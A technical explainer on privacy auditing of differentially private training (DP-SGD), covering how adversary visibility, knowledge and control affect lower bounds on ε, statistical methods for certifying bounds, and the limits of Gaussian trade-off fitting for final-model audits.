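# Hidden-state access in privacy audits: how much of a training run an adversary must see

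## What a privacy audit measures

A privacy audit is an experiment on a training procedure that is meant to protect individual records in its training data. The auditor plants a record, trains a model, and tests whether an attack on the model can detect that record. The auditor uses the attack's success rate over many repetitions to calculate a minimum for how much the training leaks. A mathematical proof about the same procedure gives a maximum. Much of the research on auditing studies the gap between these two numbers and how it depends on what the attacker can see.

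Models retain traces of their training data. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) cites an attack by Fredrikson and colleagues that recovered images from a facial recognition system. Privacy audits test the guarantee of differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) lists Google, Apple, Microsoft and the US Census Bureau among the adopters of differential privacy.

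### Differential privacy

Take a dataset D and make a second one, D′, by adding a single record. The two datasets are neighbours. A randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D) ∈ S] + δ,

and if the same inequality holds with D and D′ exchanged. In machine learning M is the training run, randomness included, and its output is the model. (Dong and colleagues use a different convention, in which neighbours differ by the replacement of one record. That doubles the most that a change of dataset can do to a sum of clipped gradients, so values of ε under the two conventions are not directly comparable.)

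Suppose ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, and consider the event that the finished model recognises Alice's photograph with more than 99% confidence. If this happens in 1% of training runs without her photograph, it can happen in at most about 2.72% of runs with it, because e^1 is about 2.72. Someone who sees the confident model therefore learns little about whether Alice was in the data. At ε = 8 the factor is about 2,981, so the guarantee sets no upper limit on how often this event happens with her photograph. It still limits rarer events. Something that happens once in a million runs without Alice can happen in at most about 0.3% of runs with her. The δ term allows a small probability beyond what the factor permits. However small ε is, the guarantee allows an output that appears once in 100,000 runs with Alice's record and never without it. For that reason Abadi and colleagues advise a δ smaller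 than one divided by the number of records.

### Training with clipped gradients and noise

Ordinary training by stochastic gradient descent adjusts a model's parameters, θ, in many small steps. At each step the trainer draws a batch of records, computes for each one the gradient (the direction in which the model's error on that record grows fastest), and moves the parameters the opposite way. Abadi and colleagues worked out the private version now in general use, DP-SGD. One step of it reads

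θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − (η / qn) · [ Σ clip(∇ℓ(θₜ; x), C) + Zₜ ],

where the sum runs over the records x in the batch, ℓ is the error or "loss", η is the step size, n is the number of records in the dataset, and Zₜ is fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC in every coordinate.

Four settings determine how private training is. Clipping shortens any gradient longer than C to length C, so no single record can shift the sum by more than C. The noise multiplier σ sets the size of the noise relative to C, so at σ = 1 the noise in any one direction is typically as large as the most that one record can contribute. The sampling rate q is the chance that a given record enters a given batch. A small q improves privacy because the record is absent from most steps and an observer does not know which ones. Increasing the number of steps T weakens privacy because every step is another chance to detect the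 record's influence.

Adding noise lowers accuracy. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with results that other researchers had published by 2022 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled images. The best accuracy was 60% at an ε of about 1, and getting above 80% required an ε of about 8. Training without privacy reached more than 99%. Trainers who want a usable model therefore tend to accept values of ε whose formal guarantee is weak, and hope that the real leakage is smaller than the guarantee allows.

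### How the proof reaches an upper bound

The guarantee for a whole run comes from combining the guarantees for its steps, which is called composition, and keeping track of the total is called privacy accounting. The simplest rule adds the ε of every step. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) puts this sum far above 10,000 for accurate neural networks trained with DP-SGD, which is too high to be useful. Abadi and colleagues got a tighter bound by tracking the whole distribution of the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probabilities under the two datasets. In their example, with a sampling rate of 1%, σ = 4, 10,000 steps and δ = 0.00001, the best general composition theorem of the time gave ε of about 9.34, and their method gave 1.26. Both bounds apply to the same training run, so an upper bound can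 be high simply because the proof is loose.

Even a careful proof of this type assumes that the adversary sees the model after every training step. Abadi and colleagues considered treating training as a black box and protecting only the final parameters. They rejected this because there is generally no useful, tight description of how those parameters depend on the data, and adding enough noise for the worst case would ruin the model. Instead, they bounded the leakage of each step, taking the results of all earlier steps as known. Dong and colleagues make this explicit in their proof, where the procedure takes a dataset and returns the entire sequence of models θ₁, θ₂, …, θ_T.

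The resulting ε also holds for someone who sees only θ_T, because no processing of an output, including discarding most of it, can make two datasets easier to tell apart. But the proof gives the same ε when the other models are kept secret, even though *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) observes that a trainer who uses DP-SGD usually releases only the final model.

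### The audit as a test between two worlds

An audit turns the definition of differential privacy into a guessing game, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a model was trained on a dataset D or on D plus a canary, an extra record chosen for being easy to detect. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (Cebere, Bellet and Papernot, 2024) describes the usual routine. The auditor flips a coin to decide whether to include the canary, trains a model, computes a score from whatever the attacker can see, and repeats. The score might be the model's loss on the canary, which tends to be lower if the model trained on it. The attacker guesses "in" whenever the score passes a threshold. Since the guarantee has to hold for every pair of datasets that differ by one record, the auditor can choose the D and canary that make detection easiest. Instead of adding a record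 (an input canary), some auditors insert a gradient whose length is the clipping norm C (a gradient canary), because the privacy proof covers any clipped gradient.

The attack's false positive rate (FPR) is how often it guesses "in" when the canary was out, and its false negative rate (FNR) is how often it guesses "out" when the canary was in.

The link to ε takes one line. Let S be the set of outputs on which the attack guesses "in". The output falls in S with probability 1 − FNR in the world with the canary, and with probability FPR in the world without it. Putting both into the definition gives 1 − FNR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, and solving for ε gives

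ε ≥ ln( (1 − FNR − δ) / FPR ).

An attack that detects the canary in 20% of the runs that contain it, and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others, shows that ε is at least ln 20, or about 3.0. No such attack could exist if the training satisfied a smaller ε at that δ. Blind guessing has 1 − FNR equal to FPR, so it gives no positive lower bound. Because the bound depends on the ratio of these two rates, an attack that detects only 1% of canaries, with a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 runs without one, shows that ε is at least about 4.6. The same argument applied to the guess "out" gives a second bound, ln((1 − FPR − δ) / FNR), and the auditor keeps the larger of the two. Both error rates are estimated from a limited number of runs, so the auditor must replace them with cautious upper limits before calling the result a lower bound.

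### The trade-off curve and μ

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The trade-off curve of the two worlds gives the lowest false negative rate that any test can reach at each false positive rate. A higher curve means that the worlds are harder to distinguish. The curve fully describes how well an adversary can do, whereas a single pair (ε, δ) only gives a lower bound on the curve, made of two straight lines.

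One family of curves matters most here. Suppose the adversary draws one number, either from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 or from a Gaussian with mean μ and variance 1, and has to say which. The lowest possible false negative rate is

FNR = Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − μ ),

with Φ the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Dong and colleagues call a procedure μ-Gaussian differentially private if telling its neighbours apart is at least as hard as this. They regard μ = 0.5 as reasonably private and μ = 1 as borderline. At μ = 3 an adversary can hold both error rates to about 7%, which they call basically non-private. The conversion back to the older parameters is exact:

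δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

For μ = 1 and δ = 0.00001 it gives ε of about 4.38.

DP-SGD closely fits this Gaussian model. If a record is certain to take part in a step, it shifts the sum of gradients by at most C against noise of standard deviation σC, so the step has μ = 1/σ. The squares of the μ values add across steps, so T such steps have μ = √T/σ. For example, 2,500 steps at σ = 50 give μ = 1. Random sampling lowers the leakage and makes the curve non-Gaussian, so accountants compute it numerically. Without sampling, the example from Abadi and colleagues would have μ = 25, and its ε would be above 400 instead of 1.26.

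Estimating μ lets an auditor get a tighter bound on ε from the same attack. At μ = 1, the best possible test with a false positive rate of 5% misses 74% of canaries. The logarithmic inequality converts those rates into ε ≥ 1.65, well short of the true 4.38, even though the attack is optimal. The auditor would need a false positive rate of about five in ten million to get 4.38 from that inequality. Solving the Gaussian formula for μ instead gives Φ⁻¹(0.95) − Φ⁻¹(0.74), which is 1 up to rounding, and converting that μ to ε gives the full 4.38. This method assumes that the true curve is Gaussian, or close to it.

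### The gap between the bounds

A privacy audit gives a lower bound on the true ε, and privacy accounting gives an upper bound. Modi and colleagues define the true ε, at a given δ, by the most revealing pair of neighbouring datasets and the most revealing event. If the two bounds match up to statistical error, the audit is tight, and a better proof or attack could not change the result. If the lower bound is above the claimed upper bound, the proof or the code is wrong. Nasr and colleagues used audits to catch bugs they had planted in DP-SGD code.

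According to *Beyond Membership* (2025), Jayaraman and Evans were the first to measure the leakage of models trained with DP-SGD, and in 2019 they found it far below the theoretical bound. *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) then reported that lower bounds on leakage matched the upper bound for the strongest adversary the proof permits, but that attacks were much weaker under realistic restrictions on the adversary.

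Nasr and colleagues measured this contrast in 2023 by auditing an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with a proven ε of 8. An adversary who saw every intermediate model and could plant gradients reached a lower bound of 7.09, or 5.80 with a more conservative statistical method. An adversary who planted one image at the start and saw only the finished model's response to it reached about 1.6. An ε of 7.09 allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 1,200, and an ε of 1.6 by a factor of about 5. Hiding the intermediate models may not explain the whole gap, because the second adversary also lost the ability to plant gradients and had to contend with random sampling. Nasr and colleagues say they could not separate these effects. The 1.6 was also their best case, and on a dataset of random pixels and labels the restricted adversary could not establish any leakage.

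Later audits have come much closer to the proven upper bound with the final model alone, under particular conditions. The questions are which levels of access allow an audit's lower bound to match the upper bound, and what to conclude when none does. A remaining gap has three possible causes, which call for different responses.

The attack used in an audit may be weak. Cebere and colleagues point out that earlier audits of the final model mostly planted a mislabelled record (a canary) and checked its loss. Such a record may produce gradients well below the clipping norm for much of training, and its loss only indirectly reflects how those gradients changed the parameters. Nobody knows in general what the worst-case canary is when the adversary can't see the intermediate models.

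A gap between the audited and proven ε may mean that the auditor trained too few models. With 1,000 models in each world, even an attack that makes no errors cannot certify an ε above about 6 at 95% confidence using the logarithmic inequality. An audit of that size would therefore show a gap at a proven ε of 8 even if the training leaked everything the proof permits. Better statistical methods reduce this problem but require further assumptions. In 2021, audits with full access and planted gradients gave a lower bound below 1 on CIFAR-10 at a proven ε of 8. Two years later, better auditing raised the bound to 7.09 without any change to DP-SGD.

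Or the proof may be loose for this adversary, because it also covers an observer who sees far more. For some simpler kinds of model, theorists have proved smaller upper bounds that hold if the intermediate models stay hidden. If something similar held for neural networks, a trainer who publishes only the final model would be adding more noise than the promised ε requires. That trainer could delete the checkpoints, add less noise, and recover some of the lost accuracy.

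## Setting down what the auditor can see, know and change

A trainer who deletes the checkpoints and adds less noise is making an assumption about the adversary. An audit can test that assumption only if the auditor states it before building the attack. The auditor states which outputs of the training run the adversary sees (visibility), what else the adversary knows about the run (knowledge), and what the adversary can change before or during it (control).

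### Visibility

An adversary with full-state access sees the model after every step, θ₁, …, θ_T. Subtracting one model from the next and rescaling by the step size gives the noisy gradient sum for that step, so the adversary can look for the canary in each step separately. If the trainer publishes only every hundredth model, the same subtraction gives the total of a hundred noisy sums, and the adversary can't tell how much each step contributed.

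With hidden-state access, the adversary sees only the final weights θ_T. If the initial weights θ₀ are public, the adversary can subtract them from θ_T to get the total of all T updates. With query access, the adversary submits inputs and reads the model's confidence in each answer, which gives the loss on any input whose label the adversary knows. Some interfaces return only the predicted label.

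### Knowledge

Auditors usually assume the adversary knows more than an outsider would, because the privacy guarantee must hold even against someone who does. In Cebere and colleagues' audits, the adversary knows the architecture, the loss function, θ₀, every training record except the canary, and the make-up of every batch. The adversary can therefore simulate training without the canary to learn how the model normally turns out. Knowing θ₀ mattered little in their tests, as commonly used random initialisations add little variance at the start and did not change the results significantly.

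What an adversary must know depends on the attack. In *Beyond Membership*, an adversary who plants a gradient must know the clipping norm C, because the gradient must have exactly that length. An adversary who plants a record doesn't need to know C.

Batch membership needs more care, because the usual upper bound assumes that the adversary doesn't know it. In the example from Abadi and colleagues (σ = 4, a 1% sampling rate and 10,000 steps), ε is 1.26 if the adversary doesn't know which batches contain the record. The record enters about 100 of those batches. If the adversary knows which ones, those 100 steps count as steps without sampling, so μ is √100/4 = 2.5 and ε is about 13. An auditor who reveals the batches must therefore compare the lower bound with 13, not 1.26. Cebere and colleagues reveal them to separate the effect of hiding the intermediate models from the effect of random sampling.

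### Control

The weakest auditor can only add an ordinary record to the training set. Stronger auditors can craft that record, replace it with a gradient canary, choose all the other records, or choose the loss function. The privacy guarantee covers all of these cases.

The proof also holds for any initial weights. *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024) uses this freedom to choose initial weights that make the canary easy to detect. With 1,000 training records and a proven ε of 10, the audits reached lower bounds of 7.21 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 6.95 on CIFAR-10. On the full datasets, the bounds fell to 6.48 and 4.96.

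Giving the adversary some kinds of control makes the audit's result uninformative. For example, if the adversary could set the learning rate to zero in every step that leaves out the canary, the model would not change in those steps, and later noise would never mask the canary's effect. Cebere and colleagues rule this out by fixing the learning rate, clipping norm and noise for the whole run.

### Why "white-box" and "black-box" mislead

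Most papers reduce these choices to two labels, and Modi and colleagues complain that the literature uses them inconsistently. For Nasr and colleagues, a white-box adversary sees the model at every update. Annamalai and De Cristofaro describe white-box access as reading the model's inner parameters and inserting arbitrary gradients. Someone who downloads a finished model can read its inner parameters but has seen none of the updates, so "white-box" does not clearly describe that person's access.

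"Black-box" has several meanings in privacy auditing. In *Optimal Guarantees for Auditing Rényi Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2026), it means that the adversary has no intermediate access and works only with inputs and outputs. Annamalai and De Cristofaro's black-box auditor also picks the initial weights, which an ordinary user of a hosted model cannot do. In research on synthetic data, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing*, the term can mean access to a fixed set of generated records, with no queries. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) adds a "grey-box" category for audits of privacy software.

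Descriptions of the same audit can disagree. Nasr and colleagues write that their strongest adversary knows everything about training except the noise and the choice of batches. Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues (2023), in *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning*, list the same adversary as controlling both. They reason that an attack that uses the exact distributions of the noise and the batches needs as much power as one that sets them.

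Modi and colleagues replace the labels with two choices, one between full and hidden state and the other between input and gradient space. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* makes nearly the same split and suggests that each audit include a short card stating the guarantee, the definition of neighbouring datasets, the sampling scheme, the access and the confidence level. Neither split covers what the auditor knows, so batch membership and initial weights still need to be listed separately.

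### Which bounds carry over

The levels of visibility have a fixed order. Let S be any set of final models. The final model falls in S exactly when the whole sequence θ₁, …, θ_T falls in the set of sequences that end in S. Any event that an adversary can observe in the final model is therefore also an event in the full sequence, and the (ε, δ) inequality for the sequence already covers it. Answers to queries depend only on θ_T, so the same argument applies again. At any given δ,

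ε(queries) ≤ ε(final model) ≤ ε(all models),

where each ε is the true value for that level of access. A selection of checkpoints that includes the last one falls between the final model and all models.

Someone who sees every model also sees the final one, so an upper bound proved for all models also holds for the final model, and a lower bound measured on the final model also holds for all models. Neither inference works in reverse. Suppose the canary enters only the first of 100 steps, σ is 1, and the other records' gradients don't depend on the model. Someone who sees θ₁ faces the noise of one step, so μ = 1 and ε is about 4.38 at δ = 0.00001. Someone who sees only θ₁₀₀ faces the noise of 100 steps, which has ten times the standard deviation, so μ = 0.1 and ε is about 0.34. An audit with full access could correctly report a lower bound near 4.38 that is false for the final model, and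 a proof could correctly give an upper bound of about 0.34 for the final model that is false for anyone who obtained θ₁.

A tight audit of the final model establishes more than a tight audit with full access. If the lower bound from the final model equals the upper bound for an adversary who sees every model in the run, then the true ε equals that number in both settings. After a tight audit with full access, the final model's ε could still be anywhere between zero and the upper bound.

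The auditor's levels of control can be ordered in a similar way. An auditor who can insert any gradient can reproduce the effect of any record, because each record contributes some clipped gradient at each step. A lower bound obtained with an input canary therefore also holds for gradient canaries. If the bound comes from a gradient canary, it applies to real records only if some record would produce the inserted gradients.

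The ordering applies to true values for one training procedure with one definition of neighbours. It does not rank attacks, so a poorly designed attack on all the models can find less than a well-designed attack on the last one.

### An experiment that varied access step by step

*Adversary Instantiation*, by Milad Nasr and four colleagues, was the first paper to strengthen the adversary in stages. Each trial was one round of the guessing game, in which a program called the crafter produced the two datasets. A second program, the distinguisher, received whatever the setting allowed and guessed which dataset the trainer had used.

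The audited models were neural networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Purchase, a set of customers' shopping records, at proven ε values of 1, 2, 4 and 10. Five of the six settings used 1,000 trials, which capped the lower bound on ε at 5.60, so no attack in those settings could have matched the proven value of 10.

**Query access with an ordinary record.** The crafter added a canary, a random record from the same source as the rest of the data, and the distinguisher guessed "in" if the finished model's loss on it was low. On CIFAR-10 at a proven ε of 4, the attack identified 1.7% of the canaries with a false positive rate of 0.2%. After allowing for sampling error, the lower bound on ε was 0.31. The raw rates would give ln(0.017/0.002), or about 2.1, so much of the gap between 0.31 and 4 came from the small number of trials. On MNIST the attack did no better than chance, perhaps because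 the digits look so alike that adding one makes little difference to the model.

To make the crafted record, the crafter first trained its own stand-in models with the trainer's settings, then altered an image to raise those models' loss on it. The distinguisher stayed the same. The lower bounds on ε rose on all three datasets, to within about a factor of ten of the proven ε.

With every model visible, the distinguisher took the average or maximum of the same record's loss over all the intermediate models. This barely helped, and the paper infers that the final model leaks almost as much as the whole sequence. That inference is weak because the distinguisher tracked only the loss on one fixed record and ignored how the weights moved at each step.

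The crafter used one test image throughout and, at each step, built a new training record meant to change the model's loss on that image. On the Purchase dataset, at a proven ε of 2, the audit's lower bound on ε rose from 0.25 to 0.37.

The crafter watched the early steps to find the weights that moved least, then inserted a gradient of length C that pushed half of those weights up and half down. The distinguisher looked for this pattern in the differences between successive models. At a proven ε of 1, the lower bound on ε was 0.3. The paper calls this almost tight, but it is under a third of the proven value, and the gap widened as the proven ε grew.

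In the malicious-dataset setting, the crafter also chose the other records and gave each the label the untrained model already predicted, so they produced almost no gradient. The crafter set the learning rate to zero so that the noise would not move the model and create new gradients. At a proven ε of 4, the lower bound was 3.6.

This last setting used 1,000,000 trials instead of 1,000, so the jump to 3.6 mixes the effect of the dataset with that of better statistics. Nasr and colleagues' 2023 audits with full-state access were tight on ordinary datasets, which suggests that the statistics explain the jump. *Adversary Instantiation* had advised theorists not to expect much from assuming natural data, and considered ruling out planted gradients more promising.

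### Matching access to deployments

In federated learning, many devices train a shared model without uploading their data. A server sends the current model to a group of devices, clips the updates they send back, and adds them together with noise. A dishonest participant sees the model in every round it joins and can send any update, which comes close to full-state access with a gradient canary. A participant who can alter only its own data is limited to input canaries. Andrew and colleagues planted fake participants with random updates and estimated a far lower ε for an adversary who saw only the final model than for one who saw every update. The lower estimate applies to one kind of attack and is not an upper bound on what others could find.

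Some trainers publish checkpoints. The standard proof covers any number of them, but a smaller ε proved or estimated for the final model alone does not cover them.

Releasing open weights gives the public hidden-state access. If the trainer fine-tuned a public model on private data, the adversary also knows θ₀ and may even have supplied it. Shanglun Feng and Florian Tramèr showed in 2024 that a corrupted pretrained model can make a chosen input produce gradients concentrated almost entirely in one weight throughout training. In that case an input canary works like a gradient canary, and an auditor who controls the initial weights is modeling a real threat.

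Users of a hosted model have query access. They can sometimes plant records too, if the trainer collects data from sources that outsiders can write to, but they can't choose gradients. As Modi and colleagues note, trainers can often limit access themselves by computing all gradients in-house and not publishing checkpoints. The privacy claim then depends on keeping those checkpoints secret.

### Audits by access and result

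The table extends a list in Cebere and colleagues' appendix. That list includes audits by Matthew Jagielski and colleagues (2020), who planted poisoned records; Santiago Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2023), who improved the statistics; Samuel Maddock and colleagues (2023), who audited federated learning; and Thomas Steinke and colleagues (2023), who needed only one training run. The additions include audits by Meenatchi Sundaram Muthu Selva Annamalai (2024), who designed a loss function for auditing, and Xiang and colleagues (2025), who worked with a single run. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) designs canaries that disturb one another as little as possible within a single run.

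Two entries differ from Cebere and colleagues' list. Cebere and colleagues say the 2021 attack that uses every model's loss is compatible with hidden-state access, but it is not. They also list Maddock's canary as a gradient, but Andrew and colleagues point out that it is a participant's data.

| Audit | Adversary sees | Auditor plants or chooses | Tight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski, 2020 | Final model | Input | No |
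| *Adversary Instantiation* | Query answers | Ordinary record | No |
| *Adversary Instantiation* | Final model's loss | Crafted input | No |
| *Adversary Instantiation* | All models | Crafted input, fixed or new at each step | No |
| *Adversary Instantiation* | All models | Gradient | No |
| *Adversary Instantiation* | All models | Gradient and all other records | Yes |
| Zanella-Béguelin, 2023 | Final model | Input | No |
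| Maddock, 2023 | All models | One participant's data | No |
| Steinke, 2023 | All models | Inputs or gradients | No |
| Steinke, 2023 | Final model | Inputs | No |
| Nasr and colleagues | Final model's loss | Input | No |
| Nasr and colleagues | All models | Gradient | Yes |
| Andrew and colleagues | Final model, or all models | Participants' updates | No |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | Final model's loss | Input and initial weights | Nearly, on 1,000 records |
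| Feng and Tramèr, 2024 | Final model | Input and initial weights | Only for logistic regression |
| Annamalai, 2024 | Final model | Loss function | Yes, for large batches |
| Cebere and colleagues | Final model | Gradient at every step | Yes |
| Cebere and colleagues | Final model | Gradient at some steps | No |
| Cebere and colleagues | Final model | Gradient and loss function | Only if batches are large relative to the noise |
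| Xiang, 2025 | All models | Gradients | No, about 4.5 at ε = 8 |
| *Beyond Membership* | Total of the noisy gradients | Gradient and all other records | Yes, for replacing a record |
| *Detectability without Interference* | Final model's responses | Crafted inputs | No |
| Modi and colleagues | Final model | Inputs, against a trainer who filters outliers | No, near 0 |

No audit in the table is tight for a neural network when the auditor can only insert an input canary and see the final model. Much of the research still addresses this case. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* lists a dozen papers on it, but only one that looks for a gradient canary in the final model and one that uses an input canary when the intermediate models are visible.

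The last column also depends on what each author counts as the whole procedure. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* classes Cebere and colleagues' audit as not tight because it loses tightness when the canary is missing from some steps. Some of the other entries marked "No" may reflect the number of trials more than the access.

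## Turning attack results into a privacy lower bound

The number of trials matters because an auditor must estimate an attack's error rates by counting its mistakes on the models that the budget allows. Auditors often compensate for having too few models by making assumptions that raise the bound. With hidden-state access, the shortage of models is worse and the usual assumptions are harder to justify.

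### From trained models to a number

Modi and colleagues set out the formally correct procedure, which runs as follows.

1. Train some models on the dataset D and some on D plus the canary, and compute a score for each. For query access, Nasr and colleagues use ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the model's confidence in the canary's label.
2. Try many thresholds on these scores, keep the one that gives the highest bound, and discard the models.
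3. Train k fresh models in each world, score them, and apply the chosen threshold.
4. Count the false alarms among the k models without the canary and the misses among the k models with it.
5. Replace each observed rate with an upper limit that allows for bad luck.
6. Put the two limits into both forms of the logarithmic inequality, and keep the larger ε.

The usual tool for the fifth step is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. Its upper limit is the largest true error rate at which the chance of a count as low as the observed one is still 2.5%. The interval uses the exact binomial distribution, so it holds for any number of models. Each limit has at most a 2.5% chance of failing, so both hold together with at least 95% confidence.

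In the earlier example, an attack with a 20% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate gave a bound of about 3.0. Suppose the auditor measured those rates on 1,000 models per world, with 200 detections and 10 false alarms. The Clopper-Pearson upper limit on the false positive rate is 1.83% and the lower limit on the detection rate is 17.6%, which reduces the bound to about 2.3.

The correction lowers the estimate most when the counts are small. If an attack raises one false alarm in 10,000 models and detects 11 canaries in another 10,000, the raw rates give an ε of about 2.4, but the corrected bound is zero. Modi and colleagues show that adding models does not raise the bound above zero if the counts stay at 1 and 11, because the correction depends almost entirely on the counts.

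Other intervals give higher lower bounds from the same data. Fred Lu and colleagues (2022) used the Katz-log interval, which bounds the ratio of the two rates directly, but Nasr and colleagues doubt that it is valid when δ is above zero. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues started from a neutral prior over the error rates and computed a range that holds 95% of the updated probability. This range is not a confidence interval, and computing it requires a numerical approximation whose effect on the bound is unclear. Cebere and colleagues saw negligible benefit from either alternative in their audits.

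### How many models a large ε requires

At best, the attack makes no errors. The upper limit p on each error rate then solves (1 − p)^k = 0.025, which gives p of about 3.69/k, so the auditor can certify an ε of at most roughly ln k − 1.3.

| Models per world | Upper limit on each error rate | Highest certifiable ε (δ = 0.00001) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.83% | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.37% | 5.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.037% | 7.9 |

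Each additional unit of ε multiplies the number of models needed by about 2.7. Certifying an ε of 8 takes about 11,000 models per world with no attack errors, and an ε of 10 takes about 81,000. Modi and colleagues trained 200 models per world in most of their audits, at proven values of ε up to 10. In those audits, this method could not have certified an ε above about 4, even with a perfect attack.

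Real attacks make errors, which makes the ceiling much lower. Suppose the two worlds differ by μ = 1, so that the true ε is 4.38, and the auditor runs the best possible test on 1,000 models per world. A stricter threshold improves the ratio of detections to false alarms, but it leaves only a handful of false alarms to count, so their rate is less certain. With typical counts, the lower bound on ε is about 1.4 at the best threshold.

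Collecting enough attack scores takes much more computation with hidden-state access. With full-state access, one run of 2,500 steps supplies thousands of scores. An adversary who sees only the final model gets one score per run, so collecting 1,000 scores in each of the two worlds requires 2,000 complete training runs. Cebere and colleagues trained 5,000 models for each experiment, and their audits of two CIFAR-10 networks with at most 11 million parameters each took about 3,500 GPU-hours in total.

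### Fitting a Gaussian curve through one point

Nasr and colleagues avoid most of this loss with the shortcut described earlier, fitting a Gaussian trade-off curve through one measured point and converting its μ to ε. To allow for sampling error, they use the Clopper-Pearson limits on FPR and FNR in μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − Φ⁻¹(FNR). For the attack with 200 detections and 10 false alarms, this gives μ of about 1.16 and ε of about 5.2, compared with 2.3 from the logarithmic inequality.

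An auditor who knows the curve can measure how often a common event occurs and calculate the probabilities of rare events, which the auditor would have to observe directly to use the logarithmic inequality. Nasr and colleagues compare this to estimating the mean and variance of Gaussian data from a few samples and then inferring the tails.

Against the strongest adversary from *Adversary Instantiation*, for whom the proven ε is nearly exact, the logarithmic inequality came close to the proven value only with 100 million observations. The Gaussian method was tight with 1,000. In the full-state audit on CIFAR-10, the Clopper-Pearson bound falls from 5.80 to 3.63 without the Gaussian method's assumed curve. The Gaussian method also raises the largest lower bound a perfect attack can give. With 1,000 models per world, that maximum is about 44 using Bayesian intervals, compared with 5.6 using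 Clopper-Pearson and the logarithmic inequality.

The auditor has to know the curve, and random sampling of batches already makes it non-Gaussian. Nasr and colleagues compute the curve numerically from the privacy accounting in their full-state audits, and add that a plain Gaussian would also do, since in practice it errs on the low side. An auditor of the final model has no such substitute, because the curve for that model alone is what the audit is meant to discover.

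### Why the fit can fail for a final model

Modi and colleagues prove that a sequence of Gaussian steps need not have a Gaussian curve once the intermediate results are hidden. Their example has two steps and a dataset d that is either 0 or 1. The first step draws X from a standard Gaussian, whatever the data. The second step draws its output from a Gaussian with variance 1 and mean d if X is at least 0, and mean 0 otherwise. The adversary sees only the second output.

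If d = 0, the output is a standard Gaussian. If d = 1, it is a standard Gaussian half of the time and a Gaussian with mean 1 the other half. The likelihood ratio rises with the output, so the best test guesses d = 1 above some threshold t. Its false positive rate is 1 − Φ(t), and its false negative rate is the average of Φ(t) and Φ(t − 1). For the curve to be Gaussian, some fixed μ would have to satisfy

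½Φ(t) + ½Φ(t − 1) = Φ(t − μ) for every t.

Differentiating both sides and dividing by the standard Gaussian density at t gives

½ + ½e^(t − 1/2) = e^(μt − μ²/2).

As t falls towards minus infinity, the left side approaches ½ and the right side approaches 0, so no μ can satisfy the equation. The proof also covers random sampling, because one Gaussian step whose batch includes the record with probability ½ produces the same pair of distributions.

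An auditor who applied the Gaussian formula here would get a different μ at each threshold: about 0.44 at t = 0, 0.56 at t = 1 and 0.74 at t = 3. The true ε at δ = 0.00001 is about 3.5, but the formula gives 1.7 at t = 0. It would overstate ε only at false positive rates of around one in a million, which are far too low for an audit of trained models to measure. The example shows that the formula's assumption is false but not that it does harm, which is consistent with the view of Nasr and colleagues that the approximation underestimates ε under random sampling.

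The Gaussian formula can greatly overstate ε for a simpler mechanism. Suppose a mechanism outputs a single bit, which is 1 with probability 0.3085 if the canary is absent and 0.6915 if it is present. An attacker who guesses "in" on seeing a 1 has false positive and false negative rates of 0.3085. Because the mechanism outputs nothing else, the true ε is ln(0.6915/0.3085), or about 0.81. The Gaussian formula gives μ = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and an ε of 4.38, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of 80, when the real factor is about 2.2.

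Training more models does not correct this error, because it comes from the assumed curve and the Clopper-Pearson interval accounts only for sampling error. With 5,000 runs in each world, the interval's limits would lower the reported figure only to about 4.0.

The probabilities in this example come from a Gaussian step with μ = 1. A mechanism that adds noise to the canary's contribution and releases only whether the result lies above the midpoint outputs exactly this bit. For an adversary who saw the noisy result itself, the true ε would be 4.38. The Gaussian formula in effect gives the leakage to an adversary with full-state access, even though the audited adversary sees only the last output. An auditor would see that the estimate matches the upper bound of 4.38 and conclude that the audit of the final output is tight, although hiding the intermediate value reduced the true ε to less than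 a fifth of that.

DP-SGD adds noise at its last step, so it never outputs a literal bit, but a neural network trained with it could still reveal little more than one bit. The canary's effect on an early step could make training more likely to settle in one region of the weights than in another, and later noise could erase everything else about that step. The adversary would then learn little from the final model beyond which region it reached. Nobody has shown how often this happens in ordinary training.

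The standard defence of the Gaussian fit is a central limit theorem by Dong and colleagues, under which the trade-off curve for many steps, each leaking a little, approaches a Gaussian curve. Cebere and colleagues rely on it where the canary enters only some of the steps. Modi and colleagues object that the proof assumes an adversary who sees the intermediate outputs. Such an adversary can add up the log-likelihood ratios of the steps, and a sum of many small terms is roughly Gaussian. An adversary who sees only the final model has one ratio, averaged over all the paths that could have led there, so the theorem does not apply.

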